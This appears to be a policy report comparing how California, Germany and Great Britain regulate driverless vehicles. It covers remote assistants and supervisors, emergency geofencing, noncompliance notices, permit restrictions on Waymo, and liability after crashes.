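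VDA 5050, the warehouse message format, is a partial model for a shared emergency order format. Such a format could include a boundary, start and end times, and an order number that later updates repeat. Dispatchers could draw the area once and send it to every company. The rules permit a shared format but don't require one, and a captain without a map still needs to be able to identify the area by address.

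### When a car cannot leave

A car may be unable to obey a geofencing order because traffic surrounds it, its battery is dead or its only exit leads past a gas leak. The geofencing rules contain no special instructions for these cases. Officials on the scene have to speak to remote staff, either on a dedicated emergency telephone line or through a two-way device at the car. The manufacturer must answer within 30 seconds in both cases.

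That is a demanding standard compared with December, when one San Francisco official spent 53 minutes on hold. Suppose the 31 calls that city staff made during the power cut had arrived at random within one hour and lasted five minutes each on average. They would have kept an average of 2.6 people busy. With three people answering, about seven calls in ten would still have waited longer than 30 seconds. Reducing that to about one call in a hundred would have taken seven people. A company therefore needs far more staff on this line than the average workload would occupy, and those staff cannot also be answering queries from the cars.

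The person who answers the call must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. The company must also have remote staff who can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The rule does not require the person who answers to be one of these staff, so a call answered in 20 seconds may still need a transfer. Because the rule joins the three abilities with "or", a company might comply, read literally, by providing only the power to immobilise, which would not help when the car is already stopped on a fire hose.

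The manual override requirement has a similar weakness. The DMV's April announcement lists access to override systems among the new requirements, but the deployment rules require an override to work for police and firefighters only "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped" with one. If it is, the manufacturer must train them to use it. San Francisco's mayor has cited reports that overrides did not work as designed on 4 July, so a practical test with local crews would be more useful than a training video.

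The rules should at least produce better figures on how often first responders have to move cars themselves, which Waymo and the city disputed after the power cut. Manufacturers must now report each vehicle immobilisation, how long it lasted, whether a first responder drove the car away, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars blocked a lane within 50 metres of each other.

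A stop counts as an immobilisation only if the car is in an active lane, cannot continue driving, and needs retrieval or a human driver. A car that waits five minutes for a remote answer and then drives on doesn't qualify. Waymo says its crews retrieved 62 cars in December and responders moved two. If those figures are complete, about 4% of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout area would have counted as immobilisations, and the DMV would have missed most of the obstruction.

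### Who may work in the control room

The rules set different standards for remote drivers and remote assistants.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid, held for at least three years | Valid |
| Individual permit from the DMV | Yes | No |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No standard |
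| Training | Certified for each task | Certified for each type of request |
| Power to stop the car in its path and keep it there | Yes | Yes |

The final row shows a substantial change from assistants only offering suggestions. In California, an assistant must be able to stop the car and keep it stopped. During a traffic stop, neither an assistant nor a remote driver may make the car move unless an officer directs them to. An assistant still depends on the ADS to drive the car, however.

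The licence requirement does not settle the dispute over Waymo's staff in the Philippines, because a Philippine licence may be enough for an assistant. The rules require a valid licence but do not specify an American one, and the manufacturer must record where each licence was issued. The separate certification for each type of request is the more relevant safeguard, since it could cover California's traffic laws directly.

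### Dispatchers count as the manufacturer's staff

SAE International and California's definition of the dynamic driving task both separate dispatch from driving. But the DMV puts dispatching and remote driving in one regulatory class, remote operations support, which it defines as work a person does at a distance to support a vehicle on the road. Its other examples are remote assistance and customer support.

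Anyone the manufacturer authorises to do any of this work is its "designee". The DMV may refuse a permit if an act or omission by the manufacturer's agents, employees, contractors or designees creates an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer can therefore face consequences if a dispatcher repeatedly sends cars into a closed street, even if another company employs the dispatcher.

The arrangement gives the state one company to pursue, but it is a poor fit for a service like Uber and Waymo's in Austin. The definition covers a human who dispatches, whereas software assigns most trips. Emergency geofencing messages also go to the manufacturer. Unless the manufacturer passes them to the dispatching company, that company may keep accepting bookings inside the closed area, and each car's ADS will have to reject them one by one. Sending the dispatcher a copy of each message would easily solve the problem,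 but the rules do not require it.

### A notice in place of a ticket

In September 2025, a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno in front of a sign prohibiting it. Police could not ticket the car because it had no human driver, according to Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, officers who see such a violation have been able to issue the manufacturer a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance.

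1. The officer records the alleged violation, its time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the ADS was engaged.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance documents. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to both the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours.
3. The manufacturer forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it as urgent.
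4. The DMV may ask for sensor data, audio and video, and may restrict the manufacturer's permit.

The rules attach no fine to the notice, though many headlines call it a citation. The May 2024 draft of the bill was closer to an ordinary ticket. Under that draft, the manufacturer would receive a citation, which it could contest, and would have 60 days after a conviction or judgment to correct any software error that caused the violation. The DMV's notice procedure has no such deadline.

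Koopman, the safety engineer who questioned Waymo's conduct around school buses, doubts that the lack of a fine matters much, because a few hundred dollars mean little to a large company. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he argues that keeping count of violations may be enough to motivate it. If Waymo paid $300 for each of 1,000 violations a year, the fines would cost about 1.4 cents per trip at its reported 400,000 paid trips a week. Losing permission to operate at an airport or on a freeway would cost far more.

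The count of notices has to be complete, though, and the procedure for traffic stops leaves a gap. The officer may leave the only required copy in the car, so the DMV depends on the company to forward it. The state had good reason to avoid that dependence after Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. Police should send the DMV a copy of every notice, as they already must when they haven't stopped the car. The department could then divide the count by the miles that manufacturers report each quarter, which would be fairer than comparing raw counts for a fleet of 1,000 cars and one of 50.

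### From suspending a company to closing its freeways

The DMV can now limit a permit without suspending it. Under the deployment rules, it may reduce the number of cars, the hours of service or the operating area, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a person in the vehicle. The April announcement also lists speed restrictions. The DMV must give 30 days' written notice of ordinary restrictions, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

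It used that kind of power against Waymo on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless Waymos had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

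The DMV amended Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones an imminent hazard. It noted that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective work. In one of the May incidents, police chased a Waymo carrying a couple through a construction zone. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June. The company said the Route 101 encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

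The restriction suits the fault better than a full suspension would have. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, where the evidence against it is different, and can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The DMV also acted within a week, compared with about three weeks after the Cruise crash. It had the advantage this time of public videos of the traffic break and earlier dealings with Waymo over the same problem.

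Waymo may ask for a hearing within five days of receiving such an order, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an officer the director appoints from the department's staff, conducts the hearing, so the first review is not independent. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must satisfy the DMV that it has corrected the fault.

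The DMV may also immediately suspend any vehicles subject to an open federal recall of their automated driving system. That makes sense if the fault is dangerous, but a company that expects to lose its permit over a recall may be slower to announce one. The department can reduce this risk by using the power only when the cars are unsafe to drive until they are repaired.

The rules also address the reporting gap in the Cruise case. A company with a deployment permit must now give the DMV the full crash report that it gives NHTSA. If the company misrepresents safety information, the DMV can suspend its permit immediately. But the required data recorder only has to preserve the 30 seconds before a collision, and Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian afterwards. The DMV may request later footage, which the company may well have, but the recorder rule does not guarantee that it exists.

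### What industry won and San Francisco still wants

The DMV made several changes after public comment, including to the wording of the two-minute rule. Industry objected that the draft definitions of remote driver and remote assistant differed from SAE International's, and the department adopted definitions based on the SAE standard. It also stopped requiring companies to report every disengagement, which is any time a test driver or the system turns off autonomous mode. Companies must instead report failures that prevent the ADS from driving reliably. The DMV accepted the argument that routine, precautionary disengagements provided little information about safety.

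Lorry developers had objected to listing every route their vehicles would use. The DMV removed that requirement but kept restrictions on local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, citing the complexity of residential areas and school zones. Most of these changes are defensible. Counting cautious test drivers was never a good way to measure safety, and definitions that match the engineering standard make company reports easier to compare. However, the change to the rules on emergency areas left officials with no deadline for the result they need.

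Cities have much less formal power. Before deployment, a manufacturer must tell local authorities which public roads its cars will use, on what days and at what times, but it does not need their consent. In July, after the power cut and the Fourth of July gridlock, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state's transportation secretary for tighter regulation. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* and News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) list his four requests.

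| Lurie's request | What the state already requires | What the request would add |
|---|---|---|
| Keep disabled cars from blocking lanes | Reports on immobilised cars; remote staff who can intervene | A duty to clear the lane quickly |
| Change routes and service during emergencies | A direction to the fleet after an official's message | Action without waiting for a message |
| Share live operational data with the city | Advance notice of roads and hours; later reports to the DMV | A current view of the fleet |
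| Prove by testing that the fleet can handle surges | A safety case and minimum test mileage | A test of many cars under stress |

The fourth request is probably the most valuable. Before deploying a robotaxi, a manufacturer has to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Ten cars could do that in a few months, but this wouldn't show what happens when 800 cars need help at once. A company could test much of this by sending its real control room hundreds of simulated requests while officials call the emergency line.

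Live data on where robotaxis are would also help the city. On 4 July, a geofence was already in place, but robotaxis still struggled in the crowds, according to the head of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition. A geofence keeps cars out of one area but may concentrate them just outside it. If city staff could see a cluster forming, they would have time to ask the company to spread the cars out. They would need only the cars' positions and status, not the passengers' names or full journeys.

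California's transportation department told CBS News that it was preparing a statement in response to Lurie. Waymo said it appreciated his input and pointed to its service during the city's World Cup matches, according to News Anyway. That service is relevant to his request for surge testing, but a planned event with working traffic lights is a weaker test than a blackout.

### The uncertain basis of the Fleet Week restriction

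In October, San Francisco's transport agency announced a robotaxi boundary around the northern waterfront for Fleet Week, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Friday, Saturday and Sunday. CBS News reported that robotaxis could not enter the area, but also that the boundary applied to pick-ups and drop-offs, which might still allow cars to pass through. The agency said it wanted to avoid congestion and protect pedestrians.

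The emergency geofencing power is unlikely to be the legal basis, because the law requires a sudden and unexpected occurrence and Fleet Week is a scheduled event. Officials could have issued an order if a crowd crush or a fire had occurred during the event, but not for three days of expected traffic.

An ordinary street closure is also an unlikely explanation, because taxis and human-driven Uber and Lyft cars could still serve the area. The DMV could have restricted the companies' permits, but the agency's announcement, as CBS News reported it, mentions no such order and cites no law. A voluntary agreement with the companies is therefore the most plausible explanation, but it is unconfirmed. If a company refuses next year, the city could enforce a permit condition through the DMV, but might have to persuade the company to renew a voluntary agreement.

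### Federal pressure and other states

In the minutes before somebody sends an emergency order, the car has to recognise the emergency by itself. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to major developers of automated vehicles about cars that could not do so reliably. According to News Anyway, the letter documented cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire, flashing lights and traffic cones. NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and planned to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions.

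The traffic break on Interstate 280 shows why the federal concern is separate from California's messages. The police cars were moving, so any street address given for the closed area would have been out of date within seconds. The Waymo needed to recognize what the patrol cars were doing, and better messages would not have helped it do that. A car would still need a message about a gas leak around the corner, even with better perception.

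A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district lies south of San Francisco, would require companies to improve how their vehicles perform in emergencies. Lurie and the city's transit and public safety officials support it. The requirement would apply nationwide, but it could also displace some of California's rules, because the state's vehicle code gives way to NHTSA regulations where the two conflict. The city therefore has an interest in how strict any resulting regulation is.

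Outside California, Waymo has had more visible control over recent pauses. It suspended service in Georgia and Texas in May after its cars drove into flooded streets, but it had earlier refused the Austin school district's request for a pause. After the California order in November, it also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The California DMV has no authority in those cities, so Waymo will not need the agency's approval to resume freeway rides there.

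## Germany and the United Kingdom: laws that name who supervises

California's rules apply only within the state, but Germany and Great Britain have national statutes that require someone to oversee an autonomous vehicle in service. Germany gives this role to an individual, the technical supervisor, while Great Britain will give it to a licensed company, the operator.

Both laws came before the services they are meant to govern. On 27 April 2026, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's federal motor transport authority, told parliament's research service that no vehicle in the country held a Level 4 operating permit (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). Britain passed its statute in 2024 but still has to write most of the detailed regulations.

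### Maker, holder and supervisor in Germany

In 2021, Germany added rules for Level 4 vehicles to its Road Traffic Act as sections 1d to 1l (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). A driverless vehicle needs the technical equipment the Act describes, an operating permit from the KBA, ordinary registration and an approved operating area. An authority of the German state concerned usually approves the area, which consists of particular public streets. A 2022 ordinance sets out the procedures.

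The Act divides the continuing duties among three parties. One is the holder, the party that keeps the vehicle and uses it on its own account. In a robotaxi service, this would normally be the fleet company.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Maker | Assess the vehicle's risks, protect it against hacking, prove that its radio link is secure, declare that it meets the Act's requirements, offer training |
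| Holder | Maintain the vehicle, store its operating data, follow traffic rules that don't concern driving, make sure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks |
| Technical supervisor | Assess and release manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need, act on its fault reports, contact the passengers after a minimal risk stop |

The supervisor must be a natural person, and the authorities may ask the holder for that person's name and proof of qualifications. The Act does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle constantly, so one person could in principle look after several. If too few supervisors were on duty and requests piled up, as they did in San Francisco, no individual supervisor would be to blame for the shortage, but the holder might be, because it must ensure the work gets done.

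A booking platform that neither keeps the vehicles nor supervises them has no place in this list, whatever its contract with the fleet.

No vehicle had a permit in April, so the division of duties has not yet been tested in regular service, although many German cities have Level 4 public transport trials. Volkswagen aimed to put a driverless version of its ID. Buzz van into service with business customers in 2026, according to the Bundestag's research service, and Mercedes-Benz had similar plans for its S-Class. If a city's transport company bought the vans, Volkswagen would be the maker and the transport company the holder. The supervisors could be the transport company's own employees or, apparently, another firm's, since the Act has a data protection rule that applies only when the holder uses its own staff.

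### Getting past a broken-down lorry

Suppose one of these vans comes up behind a broken-down lorry on a narrow street. The van can get past only by crossing a solid white line, which traffic law forbids.

1. The van brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The Road Traffic Act defines this more strictly than SAE International does, because the van has to stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights.
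2. The van proposes one or more manoeuvres, such as crossing the line when the oncoming lane is clear, and sends the supervisor data with which to judge them.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data are good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety, the supervisor must release it.
4. The van drives around the lorry by itself.

The van may not depart from a traffic rule on its own, and the supervisor may not simply leave it where it is. A supervisor would probably breach the Act by refusing every proposal for fear of blame, or by approving them all without checking them.

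If the van cannot propose a manoeuvre, perhaps because its software cannot interpret the roadworks ahead, it may request one from the supervisor. The van must still check the manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If that manoeuvre would endanger other road users or bystanders, the van must not carry it out and must put itself into a minimal risk condition.

Waymo says it designed its cars to reject unsafe suggestions. Germany makes this ability a condition of the operating permit, so a regulator can demand proof of it before the first trip.

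However, the duty to refuse protects people but not property, so an order to drive over a fire hose might not trigger it unless the software inferred that firefighters depended on the water. The duty also works only if the van detects the danger, so it would not have helped in Austin, where a Waymo car accepted a wrong answer about a school bus.

### Who may stop the van and who may move it

The supervisor or anyone in the van may deactivate the driving function at any time. The van then brings itself to a minimal risk condition, so a passenger who deactivates the function on a fast road doesn't control where the van stops.

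| Decision | Who may take it | Who may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the van | The ADS, the supervisor or an occupant | Nobody |
| Break a traffic rule to get past an obstacle | The supervisor, by releasing a manoeuvre | The ADS, if people would be in danger |
| Steer and brake | The ADS | The supervisor or an occupant, only by deactivating it |
| Withdraw the operating permit | The KBA | A court, but an appeal does not delay the withdrawal |

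The van in the example therefore moves only if the supervisor and the ADS both accept the manoeuvre. A warehouse robot under VDA 5050 works in much the same way. The arrangement is sensible for avoiding collisions, but it leaves nobody able to force the van to clear the road.

A firefighter outside the van has no power over it under these provisions. If she climbed in, she would arguably become an occupant and could deactivate it, but she would usually want it to move. While considering the bill, the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents the German states, asked for a clause on signs and instructions from police officers, but the Act's list of technical requirements has no such clause. The van must still obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers, which probably cover a police officer's hand signals, but its maker gets little guidance on how well it must interpret them.

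Germany's rule on lost connections could also make many vehicles stop at once. A vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks, in particular the link to the supervisor. If a mobile network failed across Hamburg, every driverless vehicle that lost its link would have to stop at about the same time, as Baidu's cars reportedly did in Wuhan. The law requires vehicles to stop in the safest possible place, which should keep most of them out of the fast lane of a ring road, provided that a safer place is within reach and unoccupied. The authority that approves an operating area would do well to check where as many as fifty vehicles could stop at the same time.

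### When the remote person counts as the driver

The technical supervisor never steers. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on German roads since 1 December 2025, in a trial limited to five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The official text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver while that person is steering it or should be.

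The remote driver must be in Germany and work for the holder as an employee. The driver must also be at least 21, have held a licence from the EU, the wider European Economic Area or Switzerland for three years without a break, and have no more than three penalty points. A Tesla operator in Texas who took over a car in Berlin would break the German rule, as would a contractor working in Berlin.

Shi and colleagues distinguish between continuous remote driving, in which a person drives an entire trip from a distance, and event-based remote driving, in which an ADS hands over control for one difficult stretch. The ordinance suits continuous remote driving best because it applies to ordinary approved vehicles with remote equipment added. It does not change the Road Traffic Act's sections on automated vehicles, so a robotaxi company that wanted Tesla-style takeovers would presumably need to satisfy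 both sets of rules.

The ordinance expresses delay as the distance the vehicle travels without the remote driver's control while data are in transit. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, this is 2.1 metres at 30 km/h and 3.5 metres at 50 km/h. A limit in metres allows less delay as the vehicle goes faster, and residents can picture it more easily than one in milliseconds.

The KBA can demand access to these vehicles' software and algorithms, and it can suspend a permit while it investigates. It must withdraw a permit if the holder withholds or falsifies information relevant to it, or if the KBA cannot rule out danger to life or limb. Read literally, the second ground would apply to every vehicle. The parallel rule for operating areas is more realistic because it applies only when the danger exceeds the ordinary risk of local traffic.

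The holder also has to pay for independent scientific research on how remote driving affects traffic and the drivers. This research must produce annual reports and a final report after 36 months. No company in the congressional dispute over remote staff had a comparable duty.

### Who pays after a crash in Germany

Germany kept its basic rule for compensating victims. The holder is liable for injury and damage that arise from the vehicle's operation, even if nobody was at fault. Only force majeure excuses the holder, and a software failure normally doesn't qualify, according to the Bundestag's research service. The victim can claim directly from the holder's insurer without first finding out what went wrong.

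For automated vehicles, parliament doubled the limit on this liability to €10 million for personal injury. If a minibus crash left ten people with losses of €1.5 million each, their claims would total €15 million. They could recover the last €5 million only by proving that somebody was at fault or that the vehicle was defective.

German law puts the technical supervisor in a better position than an ordinary driver. It presumes that a driver caused the damage through fault, and the driver has to disprove it, whereas a claimant who sues the technical supervisor must prove at least negligence in one of the supervisor's duties. Remote staff who steer the van count as its drivers and face the presumption, but those who release a manoeuvre do not, even if the result is the same. The holder's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, which seems fair to an employee who may decide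 dozens of cases in a shift.

Once the insurer has paid, it can try to recover the money from the maker, but it has to prove a defect or a breach of duty. Such claims often fail because the systems are complex and outsiders have limited access to the data. A new EU product liability directive expressly counts software as a product and eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. In May, Germany still had only a ministry draft.

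The holder's records may also help, since a victim can demand the data needed for a claim. Under the Road Traffic Act, these records include the software version, the delay on the radio link, every released manoeuvre and every external command the vehicle received. The holder must store them only for particular events, such as crashes, near misses, supervisor interventions and disruptions. They might therefore not cover an uneventful trip down a dead-end street, which was the information that residents of Battleview Drive in Atlanta lacked.

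### Two responsible companies in Great Britain

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024. It allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle that can travel "autonomously", safely and legally in at least some places and circumstances. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A robotaxi that needs a safety monitor ready to stop it would not meet this definition, but one whose remote assistants wait for requests could.

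No vehicle can be authorised until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The transport secretary must publish the statement and get it through both Houses of Parliament. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal when it drives itself. The entity may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership between them, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

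Vehicles that can travel without a responsible person inside also need a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during a journey. The operator would have to know where its vehicles are and keep them insured and maintained. The entity would be the first to answer for a robotaxi that ran a red light because of its software, while the operator would be the first to answer if the vehicle then stood in a junction for an hour and nobody picked up the phone.

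A journey meets the Act's definition if, at any point, the self-driving feature is engaged or nobody in the vehicle is controlling it. An operator that took over by remote control therefore could not claim that its responsibility had ended when the software stopped driving.

Other vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a trip, with somebody in the driver's seat. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls that person the user in charge, who commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives itself. There are exceptions, such as using a vehicle in a dangerous state. The vehicle may issue a "transition demand", a warning that the user must take control within a set period. It must keep driving safely during that period and deal safely with the situation if the user does nothing. These rules do not apply to a robotaxi passenger, who has no driving role.

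### Sanctions and prison terms for false safety information

The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction. The secretary can also suspend one temporarily on suspicion alone while officials make enquiries, and the suspension takes effect as soon as the company receives notice. A regulator with this power could have barred Waymo's cars from streets with school buses after the first illegal pass in Austin, without waiting for a recall to fix the problem.

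Three milder sanctions are available against the self-driving entity and the operator.

| Notice | What it can require |
|---|---|
| Compliance notice | Action to prevent the same failure from happening again |
| Redress notice | Compensation or another remedy for road users who have suffered loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance |
| Monetary penalty notice | A payment, with daily additions while the failure continues |

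Regulations will set the maximum penalty and may tie it to the company's turnover. That would address Koopman's objection that fines of a few hundred dollars mean little to a large company.

The Act also lets officials gather evidence themselves. They can order a company to produce documents or to bring in an employee or contractor for questioning, in person or by video, even if that person has no other connection to the United Kingdom. If these orders fail or would take too long, a court can issue a warrant to search the premises, examine computers and seize material. Had the Act applied in the Cruise case, an official could have required the company to take all reasonable steps to produce the remote assistants on duty that night for questioning. Separate statutory inspectors will investigate incidents to learn how to prevent them, without assigning blame.

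The heaviest penalties are for offences involving safety information. A company commits an offence if it gives the transport secretary false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information it is required to give. It has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. Prosecutors don't have to prove that it meant to deceive anyone, which was the hard question about Cruise. Individuals can also be guilty, including a person the company nominated as responsible for the information and a senior manager who consents to the offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

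The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk and somebody is later killed or seriously injured in an incident of that kind. Cruise left the dragging out of its account after the pedestrian was already hurt, so a similar omission in Britain would probably fall under the five-year offence. The longer sentence would become possible if another of the company's cars later dragged somebody in the same way.

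### A British scheme that mostly isn't running yet

These powers were mostly not yet in use in 2026. The Act leaves the operator licensing scheme, the detailed authorisation requirements and the size of the fines to later regulations. When it passed, the aim was to have the first self-driving vehicles on the roads in 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?*. By September 2026, the government's target for full implementation was 2027, according to Carrilho, writing for the compliance website Net Zero Compare.

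In 2025 the UK government announced that companies would be able to apply to run small passenger pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit in the Act. Ministers could learn from these pilots how remote staff and emergency services work together before settling the operator's duties.

### One crash under both laws

Suppose a driverless minibus stops because a delivery van is blocking its lane. Its software has lost track of an oncoming cyclist and proposes pulling out across the solid line. The cyclist is visible on the remote supervisor's screen, but the supervisor overlooks her and approves the manoeuvre. The minibus hits her, causing her losses of 200,000 in the local currency. Investigators attribute 70% of the blame to the software and 30% to the supervisor.

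In Germany, the cyclist claims from the holder's insurer and gets her money without proving any of this. The insurer can then claim €140,000 from the maker if it can prove the software defect. It will normally pay the supervisor's €60,000 itself, because its policy also covers the supervisor. If it can't prove the defect, it pays the full €200,000 and may raise the holder's premium, so a bus company could end up paying for an error in software that it didn't write and cannot inspect.

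In Britain, an older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If the vehicle was driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, then seeks to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The cyclist is therefore in much the same position as in Germany, and so is the insurer, which has to work out afterwards who was to blame.

The two countries differ more in what regulators can do next. Pulling out in front of the cyclist would probably count as a traffic infraction. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the self-driving entity can avoid a sanction only if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement. The software contributed 70% here, so the entity cannot avoid a sanction on that ground, and it could not do so even if the software had contributed only 5%.

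Whether the operator can be sanctioned depends on regulations that don't exist yet. It can be sanctioned for breaking a requirement, but not simply because one of its staff made a mistake. If the rules require only training and reasonable shifts, an operator that provided both has complied. The entity would then be the only company that could be sanctioned for the infraction, even if the supervisor was entirely to blame. The regulations could avoid this by requiring the operator to respond competently to each request, but they would have to define competence in a way that allows for honest errors.

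| | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist first | The holder's insurer | The vehicle's insurer |
| What the maker faces | A product liability claim, and loss of its permit if the vehicle no longer meets the requirements | A claim from the insurer, sanctions, suspension of the authorisation |
| What the remote supervisor or operator faces | The supervisor is personally liable if negligent, with insurance cover | The operating company faces sanctions if it broke a licensing requirement |

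Germany names an individual as supervisor, which makes it easy to establish who approved a manoeuvre but is less useful for finding out why that person overlooked a cyclist. The reason may have more to do with a poor camera image or fatigue in the eleventh hour of a shift. The holder's duties under German law partly cover such causes. Britain addresses them more directly by licensing a company, which can afford to fix them.

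### Objections from industry and others

German industry complains mostly about approvals. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom objects that adding neighbouring streets to an operating area can amount to a new approval and require changes to all the documents. Bitkom wants a simpler procedure when the type of service and the safety concept stay the same. It also wants one national body, perhaps the KBA, to approve operating areas, and eventually wants approvals to be valid across the EU. It also asks for technical supervision rules that are practical for larger fleets.

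There is a good case for the slimmer procedure. If a company already serves forty similar streets, the authority learns very little from a full file on the forty-first. But somebody with local knowledge should still check whether the new street has a school, a fire station or a level crossing. Germany's system gives a regional authority the power to decide, which San Francisco and the Austin school district lack. A single national office might decide more consistently but with less knowledge of the place.

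According to an expert statement on the 2021 bill, published by the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, the draft had no rule allowing a neutral body to demand a software update or have a vehicle deactivated if it proved dangerous in traffic. The statement compared this with the rules for human drivers, who collect penalty points and may have to retrain. The 2022 ordinance has since added market surveillance by the authorities, and the KBA can withdraw a permit with immediate effect. These powers address much of the criticism, but the state still has no technical means of its own to stop a vehicle.

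Privacy is another problem. The Bundestag's research service notes a tension between EU data protection law and the data the Act requires for investigating crashes. Uncertainty about what data insurers may see can delay settlements. Storing data only around particular events reduces the intrusion, and a clear rule on insurers' access would probably remove most of the delay.

In Britain, the main objection is that Parliament left too much out of the law. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the omissions were deliberate, so that the government could adjust the rules as the technology changed. The Cruise and San Francisco cases support that reasoning, because each exposed a problem that few legislators would have foreseen. The drawback is that a company planning a service in 2026 could look up the 14-year sentence but not how many remote staff it would need.

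CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out that a redress notice can follow harm as minor as "inconvenience" or "annoyance". But the company must also have breached a requirement, or the vehicle must have committed a traffic infraction. If fifty empty cars annoyed residents by turning round lawfully on a quiet street, the minister would have no power to act unless the operator's licence dealt with it.

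### What the UN regulation adds

The Bundestag's research service found that studies and companies cite the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the largest obstacle to selling Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. EU approvals for fully automated vehicles have so far covered only small series of up to 1,500 a year. The new UN regulation on automated driving systems, whose formal approval China Daily reported in 2026, should help by giving countries a common standard for the vehicle. It combines a review of the maker's safety management with a safety case, tests and monitoring of vehicles in service. Countries that use it for type approval could accept each other's results, so a maker would not have to prove the same braking and detection abilities again in each market. But the regulation covers vehicles and their makers, so national law will still determine whether a supervisor in Hamburg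 may send a van across a solid line and whether an operator in London pays a penalty for a slow response.
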